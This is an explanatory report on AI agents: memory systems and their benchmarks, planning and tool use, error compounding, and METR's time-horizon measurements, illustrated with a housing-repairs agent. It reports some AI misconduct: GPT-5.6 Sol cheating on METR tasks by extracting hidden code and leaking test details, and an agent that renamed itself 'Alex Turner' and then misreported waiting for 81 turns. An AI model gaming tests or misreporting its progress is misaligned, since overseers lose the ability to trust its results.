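| Simple retrieval | 649 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 3,514 | 24.5 | 25.7 | 8.1 | 37.4 | 64.9 |
| Retrieval plus worked examples | 969 | 32.2 | 40.7 | 12.2 | 51.9 | 77.6 |

Simple retrieval used 97% fewer tokens than including the whole conversation and did about as well or better on most questions. A-Mem, a more elaborate system, used over five times as many tokens as simple retrieval and scored lower in every category. The worked examples helped, but the researchers made them from questions with known answers, which a deployed agent often won't have.

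High scores in the last column can also be misleading, because a model that always declines to answer would get full marks there. When given worked examples, the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B scored 96 on questions without an answer and 6 on questions that require combining several facts.

Sheverev and colleagues argue that researchers should judge memory by how well it restores the context a model needs within a fixed limit on retrieved text. They compared memory systems on 66 questions about 81 scientific papers. With no limit, Graphiti, which stores dated facts in a graph, scored highest at 8.04 out of 10, but it returned about 2.6 million characters per question. At a target of 30,000 characters, roughly 7,500 tokens, Graphiti's score fell to 5.27, while simple retrieval scored 7.25, the researchers' own system Theoria 7.19 and Mem0 6.97. The differences among those last three could be due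 to chance. The result is more credible because it doesn't favor the researchers' own system.

Graphiti's drop overstates the effect of the budget, because the limited version also returned only extracted facts, not the papers' text. The budgets also weren't exactly equal, since Graphiti still returned 59,000 characters, while another system, Hindsight, never returned more than 19,000.

The budget also leaves out the time and money needed to build the store. For a second collection of 252 papers, Theoria took about ten hours and $30 of model use, compared with a minute and a half for simple retrieval. Adding keyword search to vector search raised simple retrieval's score on that collection by half a point, tying it with Theoria and Mem0. Sheverev and colleagues think keywords helped because the papers are full of distinctive names. Repair records are full of part numbers and addresses, so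 a housing association should try this combination before paying for anything more complicated.

### Developers' own figures

Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems and found that half of the developers used a single benchmark and reported nothing about efficiency. LoCoMo and LongMemEval accounted for 62% of all benchmark results. The 82.8% that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT also measures factual recall, so it gives buyers little evidence of whether later tasks go better.

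A memory product's design may contribute little to a good recall score. The developers of MemPalace, which organises memories into the rooms of an imaginary palace, claimed that the right passage was among the first five results for 96.6% of LongMemEval questions. According to Sheverev and colleagues, an independent analysis found that this result came from an ordinary vector search over the original text, and that switching on the palace structure lowered the score.

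In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put their own product, MemoryLake, through a harder test. It averaged 20.5% across the five subjects, while the next best method, using the full history, averaged 13.6%. MemoryLake completed 25 of 260 tasks, compared with 17 for the full history. The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error overlap and that they did not match costs. MemoryLake did worse in group travel, where it met 43% of the added requirements and the full history met 53%, although neither completed a trip.

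Anthropic's reported 39% gain on an internal agent evaluation is hard to interpret for similar reasons. As with Harvey's sixfold rise, the starting score matters. A 39% improvement would raise a score of 10% to 13.9%, and a score of 60% to 83.4%. The gain is also evidence about memory only to the extent that memory was what changed between the two runs. Outsiders can't repeat the evaluation because it is internal.

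### How memory makes an agent worse

Outdated facts are the most obvious danger, and the low scores for resolving conflicts suggest that current systems handle them badly. Incomplete recall can be just as harmful. In one group-travel task, an agent using MemGPT had to plan for a traveller joining a trip from St. Petersburg in March 2022. The memory system returned a restaurant's name but not the trip's date or starting point. The agent then searched for a flight from New York in March 2026.

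Irrelevant memories can distract a model from its current situation. Huang and colleagues varied how many memory entries they retrieved. More entries improved answers to questions about conversations, but on household tasks the best method's success rate fell by about seven percentage points as the number rose from one to five. They suggest that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from the current scene and the list of possible actions. Their attention measurements, taken on a smaller model, fit this explanation only loosely. On household tasks, the share of attention on the retrieved text rose from 34% to 44%, but the share on the current situation fell only from 19% to 17%. The repairs agent could still do worse with ten old jobs about damp than with only the one about the bath upstairs.

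General lessons can leave out details the agent needs. On MemoryArena, ReasoningBank, which turns past attempts into reusable strategies, got 27% of the shopping purchases right, compared with 58% for the full history. A lesson such as "check that products are compatible" doesn't help an agent that has lost the record of what it bought. Yet a method of the same kind did best on household tasks with Qwen3-32B, completing 43 of 134. Neither experiment tested whether agents applied lessons too widely, so the harm from a wrong generalisation, such as blaming the shared riser for every stain, is still unmeasured.

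An agent can also repeat a mistake because its memory dropped the record of the first attempt. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a hidden grid. When the memory kept a list of previous shots, leading models repeated a shot at most 0.5% of the time. When it dropped the list, they did so between 77% and 91% of the time, and Claude Opus's average fell from 6.75 hits a game to 0.375. The experiment used only eight boards for each condition, but the difference is very large. Neither Opus nor Claude Sonnet ever indicated that it couldn't remember where it had fired.

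## How does an agent plan and carry out a long task?

An agent carries out a long task by repeating a short cycle. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and chooses an action. The harness runs that action with a tool and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses the next action. The cycle ends when the model reports that it has finished or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

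### The agent loop

Researchers describe this cycle as a partially observed decision process:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ O(sₜ₊₁)

bₜ₊₁ = U(bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

aₜ₊₁ = π(g, bₜ₊₁)

The state s is the true situation, such as where the water in flat 12 comes from and which specialists are free. An action a may change the state, and T gives the probability of each new state (the sign ~ means "drawn from"). The agent receives only an observation o, such as a photograph or a tool's reply, and never the state itself. It uses o to update the belief state b, its record of what the situation probably is. The model π then uses b and the goal g to choose the next action.

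In textbook versions, the belief state is a set of probabilities. Suppose that in June the stain had a 70% chance of coming from the bath seal and a 30% chance of coming from a pipe. After a reseal, the stain would return 10% of the time if the seal was the cause and 90% if it was a pipe. If it returns, the probability of a pipe leak rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%.

A language model normally doesn't do this calculation. Du points out that an agent's memory takes the place of the belief state, so a sentence such as "resealing did not cure the stain" replaces the 79%. The sentence is easy to read, but it doesn't record how likely each explanation is.

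Here is the loop for one short task, booking a leak specialist for flat 12 this week:

| Step | Tool call | Result | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search past jobs in flat 12 and the flat above | Bath above resealed in June | Book a leak specialist, not a plumber |
| 2 | Read the tenant's contact notes | Works nights, no calls before noon | Look for an afternoon visit |
| 3 | List specialists' free times | Thursday 10:00, Friday 14:00 | Try Friday |
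| 4 | Book Friday 14:00 | Error: time no longer free | List the times again |
| 5 | List free times | Thursday 10:00, Thursday 15:30 | Try Thursday afternoon |
| 6 | Book Thursday 15:30 | Job 4471 created | Check the booking |
| 7 | Read job 4471 | Leak detection, flat 12, Thursday 15:30 | Message the tenant and stop |

### One step at a time, or a plan in advance

The agent in the table decides each step after it gets the result of the previous one. *ReAct* (2022) describes this method, in which the model alternates between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action. The method suits the repairs task because the first result changes which trade to book.

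The early evidence for ReAct was weaker than its popularity suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on simulated household tasks and found that the gains came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from alternating reasoning with action.

An agent can instead write the whole plan first and then execute it, which requires fewer calls to the model. Suppose the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500. The model processes 24,500 input tokens if it chooses the seven actions one at a time, but about 6,000 if it writes one plan at the start and a second after the failed booking.

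*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that plans one step at a time with one that writes a full plan first, on about 3,000 questions that require looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia. The full-plan agent revised its plan only when a tool call failed. It was about as accurate as the step-by-step agent and used a third to a half as many tokens.

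That result depends on failures being visible. If the repairs agent had started with the plan "find a plumber, book the plumber", every call would have succeeded and nothing would have triggered a new plan, even though the June record shows a plumber is the wrong choice. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that the right method depends mainly on how uncertain the environment is, though they add that nobody has tested this cleanly. A housing association could reasonably use a fixed plan for annual boiler checks and step-by-step decisions for leaks.

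### Searching over alternatives

Both methods can go wrong by choosing the option that looks best now. Suppose the model gives "send a plumber" a score of 0.8 and "test the pipes" a score of 0.6. It then estimates that the plumber's visit would lead to another stain, worth 0.1, and that the test would lead to the right repair, worth 0.9. The plumber now totals 0.9 and the test 1.5, so an agent that looks one step ahead would test the pipes.

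*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that chooses each action by its immediate score can do arbitrarily badly, even if it keeps several high-scoring options open. The proof concerns the worst case and does not show how often such cases occur. The paper's look-ahead agent also has an exact model of what each action leads to, which nobody has for a practical problem such as a leaking building. In experiments with a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, forcing a correct first move removed the differences between the methods, so most of the loss in performance came from the first decision.

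Search methods extend the look-ahead to many steps. Tree of Thoughts has the model write several partial solutions, rate them and go back when one looks poor. According to *GATS* (2026), a later system called LATS adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of actions and makes more attempts on branches that have done well. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, since three options at each of four steps already give 3⁴ = 81 sequences. Search also needs a simulator or actions that the agent can undo. The repairs agent, for example, can't send out three contractors to find out which one was right.

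*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests all of these methods with the same models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

| Method | Household tasks | Software fixes | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 44 | 38 | 46 |
| One step at a time, with a written plan in the context | 48 | 36 | 47 |
| Fixed plan, no changes | 56 | 37 | 37 |
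| Replanning after each step | 63 | 40 | 39 |
| Orchestrator that gives sub-goals to workers | 84 | 44 | 54 |
| Search over several complete plans | 92 | 40 | 58 |

Search did best in two of the three columns, but it gets several attempts at each task. Giving the orchestrator three retries raised its score on household tasks to 96%, so search's lead there may come entirely from the extra attempts.

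Putting a plan in the context made little difference, partly because the agents often didn't follow it. On the household and software tasks and a second set of web tasks, the three models completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, and did so least often when the plans were long. These percentages are rough, because the results from the program that checked the runs matched human readers' judgments only moderately well, and the readers' judgments matched each other no better.

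Oota and colleagues also had another model rate each plan for quality. On household tasks, the ratings were almost unrelated to success, with correlations of 0.18 or less. The fact that a plan looks sensible to the officer approving it is therefore not evidence that the job will go well.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

To call a tool, the model needs the tool's name, a description of what it does and a list of its arguments. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a business system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in late 2024, replaces these connectors with a common format. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of the booking system and lists the available tools. The harness puts that list into the model's context, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results.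 With 5 agents and 20 systems, an organisation needs at most 25 pieces of connecting software instead of 100 separate connectors.

MCP standardises the format of a call, but the model still generates the content, so a request to send a plumber to the wrong flat can be valid MCP. The protocol also doesn't establish that a server is trustworthy.

Tool design affects how well an agent recovers from a failed call. Otani and colleagues give the example of a call that uses the label "employees" when the database's label is "employee_counts". In most of their experiments, the software automatically matched labels that were nearly right, and returned the ten closest labels if it found no valid match. With only an error message, the model would have had to guess again.

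### Dividing the work among sub-agents

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents, each with its own context window. Only parts that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Otani and colleagues give the example of asking whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. Answering takes four tool calls, but three must happen in sequence: finding Instagram's parent, looking up that company's staff and making the comparison. The work therefore takes three rounds, even with unlimited sub-agents.

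Separate contexts also keep the details of one part of a task from cluttering the others. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that divides the task into a graph of sub-goals, so that an error in one can be corrected without disturbing the rest. The paper reports that this method used up to 82% fewer tokens than others. In *ReAcTree* (2025), an agent can create sub-agents for sub-goals as it works, and each sub-agent reports success or failure to the agent above it.

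The weak point is the handover from the orchestrator to a sub-agent. If the orchestrator asks for "a leak specialist this week" and leaves out the tenant's working hours, the sub-agent may book a visit for ten in the morning, when the tenant is at work, and correctly report that it did what was asked. Chen and colleagues cite research in which dividing tasks more elaborately caused such mismatches, so adding sub-agents does not always help.

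### Progress files and outside checks

A task that runs for days may exceed the agent's context window or stop when a server restarts, so the agent needs a progress file that it updates after each step and reads when it resumes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lists what such a record has to cover: the requirements, the actions completed, the outputs produced and the facts discovered. For the repairs agent, a short status entry such as "job 4471 booked, tenant not yet told" is more useful than a page of narrative.

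Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored from a saved point may repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system ignores a second request with the same key. But an agent's model writes the request again after resuming, and if the wording changes, a key calculated from it will not match. The harness can prevent this by assigning one key to the job itself.

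The agent also needs to check whether each step worked. In step 7 of the example, it reads the booking back from the system, which is better evidence than its own message that it made the booking. Similarly, an agent writing code can run the tests. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information like this.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A check of the account list would have exposed the mistake.

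A check can also be too weak. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the solutions accepted on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, passed because the tests were poor or the answers had leaked into training data. The harness can also produce misleading output. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

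### Operating a screen

Many business systems have no interface for agents. If a contractor accepts bookings only through a website, the repairs agent has to use the site as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, which the model's image input turns into tokens. The model replies with an action such as "click at (400, 300)" or "type 'flat 12'". The harness moves the pointer or enters the text, waits, and takes another screenshot.

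At the patch sizes discussed earlier, a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels takes 40 × 25 = 1,000 tokens, so a task with 50 screenshots uses 50,000 tokens if the harness keeps them all. Harnesses often shrink large screenshots to save tokens. If a screenshot of a 2,560 by 1,600 screen is shrunk to half its width and height, a click the agent places at (400, 300) in the image has to land at (800, 600) on the screen. An 8-pixel error in the image then becomes 16 pixels on the screen, which may be enough to hit the next date in a calendar. On a web page, the agent can instead read the page's code, which identifies each button exactly but may omit text that appears only inside a picture.

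A screenshot is also a partial observation, because it shows one moment and only the part of the page that fits on the screen. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe a web agent that met a slow page and a pop-up banner. It proceeded as if it had reached Mark Johnson's profile while the screen still showed another user's, so it applied its actions to the wrong person. Checking the name on the page before each change would prevent this error but add steps.

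A tool call is usually better than clicking through a screen when both can do the job, because it returns a definite result and doesn't depend on hitting the right button. Some developers are also trying to have agents predict the next screen before acting. Chen and colleagues describe MobileDreamer, which generates a rough sketch of what a phone would show after each possible tap.

### Training on long tasks

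Developers can train a model to act over many steps with the reinforcement learning method described earlier for memory, which compares the reward for each of several attempts at a task with their average reward. The model makes these attempts in a simulated environment, and software checks each result and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, so the model can learn sequences of actions that would be too long or expensive for people to demonstrate.

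The method becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of success and the model makes a group of eight attempts. On a 10-step task, about 60% of attempts succeed, so the group nearly always contains both successes and failures to compare. On a 100-step task, only 0.6% succeed, and all eight attempts fail 95% of the time. When they all fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

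A success is also hard to interpret, because every step in it gets the same reward, including the useless ones. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly add rewards for individual steps. They warn that if training and evaluation use the same idea of progress, a mistake in that idea will not show up in the scores.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead branches attempts from a shared beginning, so that a difference in outcome can be traced to the steps after the branch. With a budget of about two full attempts per task, this raised scores on the harder of two groups of questions by 112%. With a budget of sixteen, the gain was between 6.5% and 10%. Branching therefore helps most when each attempt takes a lot of computation, as it does for long tasks.

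An agent learns whatever behavior passes the check used in training. If the check only tests whether a booking exists, an agent that always books the first available plumber will score well.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

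Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the length of task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is about 69 steps when the accuracy per step p is 0.99 and 346 steps when p is 0.998. Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can manage, and so can better checks.

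The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that every error is equally easy to catch. These assumptions often fail, and not always in the same direction:

- Tasks differ in difficulty. If half of them have a step accuracy of 100% and the other half 98%, the average is still 99%, but 57% of the 100-step tasks succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.
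- Accuracy falls as the history grows. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. The models needed no plan of their own, and nearly all got the first step right, yet the best of the first group they tested fell below 50% within 15 turns.
- Errors encourage more errors. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, later answers got worse, even in very large models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem.
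- Checks can share the agent's mistake, as with a description and a drawing based on the same misread photograph. If that is true of half of all errors, catching 80% of the rest brings the success rate to only 55%, well short of 82%.

Evidence from real runs suggests that agents often miss errors they could have caught. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude annotated 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the evidence. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes. Going back to a saved point would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the problem was a plan or policy that the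 agent would have followed again.

### Planning or recombining familiar plans?

In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan on their own. In their view, a model produces text that resembles plans from its training data without working out whether the actions are possible and would lead to the goal. They proposed using models to suggest plans and separate software to check them.

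Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a set of puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order. Early models failed almost completely when researchers replaced the familiar words in a puzzle with unfamiliar ones, even though its logic stayed the same, which suggests that the models were not working from the logic alone.

Newer models have overturned those results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, many far larger than PlanBench's, and used software to verify every plan. It also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings.

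| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

PlanBench has become easy for some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench task sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but solved every task in three of the four sets when it used a formal planning language. This supports one part of Kambhampati's argument, that models plan better with formal tools.

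Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the puzzles under their random names, but this does not seem to explain its score. It identified four of the eight puzzle types in its written reasoning, and lost a net seven tasks on those four types and a net seven on the other four.

The model's methods are better evidence for recombination. In the block puzzles, it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there, a well-known recipe that works for any arrangement but wastes moves. Whether applying a known recipe to a new puzzle of several hundred blocks counts as planning depends partly on how planning is defined, but the results rule out the claim that models can only reproduce plans they have already seen.

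Each puzzle came with a complete list of objects, actions and rules, and any valid plan counted, however long, so the results don't show that the same models can plan repairs. Conventional planners also solved many of the tasks in seconds on one processor, and they are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

Some failures that look like poor planning are failures to carry out a plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and measured how many steps each could complete in a single answer while staying correct at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and large models that answered without reasoning first completed at most six. The models date from 2025 and the task was adding numbers, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how much execution can vary between models even when the plan is supplied.

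Planning still matters on more realistic tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* analysed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, bad plans and forgotten information came to account for most failures. Another model labelled the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' labels on only 40 runs.

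Kambhampati's separate checker is useful whether the model reasoned its way to a plan or copied it from an old one. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any plan that calls for phoning the tenant before noon.

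## How long a task can agents complete, and how reliably?

In the most widely cited measurements, the strongest agents complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. A repairs service could not use an agent that fails half its jobs. The length of task an agent can complete falls steeply as the required reliability rises. It also falls when the tasks come from people's daily work, where instructions are vaguer and no program can check the result.

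### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring agents by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length and tests agents. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check the runs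 for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as odds:

P / (1 − P) = (H / t)^β

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and H is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1 to 1. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

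A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A repairs agent that waits three weeks for a contractor's reply has not done a three-week task, and handling a year of separate repairs does not require a one-year horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A task is long in METR's sense only if its later parts depend on its earlier ones, as when an engineer debugs a system and each fix reveals a new fault.

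The people METR times are also new to the project. They have about five years' experience on average, but they know none of the earlier conversations and local habits an employee would rely on. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An officer who has looked after the same blocks for ten years might need 20 minutes for a job that takes a newcomer two hours.

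### The measurements up to Claude Mythos Preview

*AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model. The later measurements in the table come from METR, Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | METR published a figure | 50% time horizon | Set of tasks | Source |
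|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 h 50 min | Original | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Original | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Original | Zero Shot Press |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | Expanded | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 h | Expanded | METR |

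Part of the rise comes from changes in the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

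In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so a difference of that size between figures from different months may not reflect a difference between the models.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the set has few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to estimate how long those take people rather than time them. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there is also little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded set nearly saturated, and METR warns that any figure above 16 hours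 is unreliable. The 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit, and the measurements cannot show how far above it the true figure is.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

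The result depends on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those runs out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | Outside the reliable range |

Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

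The first row, which counts cheating as failure, is the most relevant to a buyer. If a repairs agent closes a job just by changing its status in the database, the tenant still has a leak. But the row may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have succeeded with an honest attempt. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in another harness.

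### What happens at 80% and 95%

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two points determine METR's curve, which implies a 95% horizon of about 1.9 minutes. The 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon by a factor of 289 / 27, or about 10.7, and the odds of success rise from 1 to 4 between them, so the curve's slope β is ln(4) / ln(10.7), or about 0.585. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, so the task has to be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 19^(1/0.585), or about 154, and 289 minutes divided by 154 is about 1.9 minutes.

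| Required success rate | Length of task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 min | Illustrative extrapolation |
| 95% | About 2 min | Illustrative extrapolation |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Illustrative extrapolation |

The last three rows are calculated from the shape of the curve, not measured. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

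The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is much larger than compounding errors alone would produce. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 95% horizon of 21 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, which suggests that the agent can't do some fairly short tasks at all. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

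The extrapolation is therefore too pessimistic for an organisation that knows which tasks its agent can do. A housing association could run the agent on 50 past boiler checks and 50 past leaks. If it completes nearly all the boiler checks, the association can rely on it for those, even if each takes an hour. Repeating a failed job would help only with tasks where results vary from one attempt to the next. For a new kind of job, the association has no such record, so the average success rate for tasks of that length is a better guide. If that rate is 80%, a service with 1,000 jobs a month would have 200 failures to find and fix.

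Later models are more reliable as well as more capable. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. With a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the same calculation gives a 95% horizon of at most about 50 minutes. A longer 50% horizon would mean a flatter curve and therefore a shorter 95% horizon.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which is evidence against reliability falling behind. Some readers thought Claude Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon showed that it was, but *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum comment, argues that the figures were well within what chance could produce.

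### Success rates on real research work

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, and real tasks often don't. The best public evidence on real tasks comes from AI companies' own research departments, where agents have unusually skilled users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
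|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, crosses 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The point of 80% success moves much less, from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough illustration, because each curve rests on only two points, both below 50%. But it suggests that agents improved mainly by succeeding sometimes at longer tasks, while the tasks they could do dependably stayed short.

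Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's more detailed data and from figures that Google published. He finds that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He takes this as proof that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work.

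The comparison is less damaging than it looks, partly because its long horizons are projections from a general index of AI capability. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, four hours, is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Naam reports that an expert in a field may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take. If OpenAI's estimates assume such experts, most of the factor of 15 could come from how people's time is counted. The remaining gap would still matter to a housing association, whose officers are experts in their own buildings.

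The trend is also uncertain because the tasks may have changed. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the models' progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, but overstate it if they learned which requests agents handle well.

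### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it also selects the kind of work that agents do best. Reinforcement learning depends on the same sort of check, so developers can train models extensively on code and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder because the question's value may not be clear for a year.

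Passing a test is also a lower standard than the one people apply. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. METR likewise found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, and that they did worse on messier tasks.

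METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including operating computers through a screen and self-driving. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore not evidence that an agent can complete a 16-hour task on a contractor's booking website.

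METR has been moving towards tasks that require judgement. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

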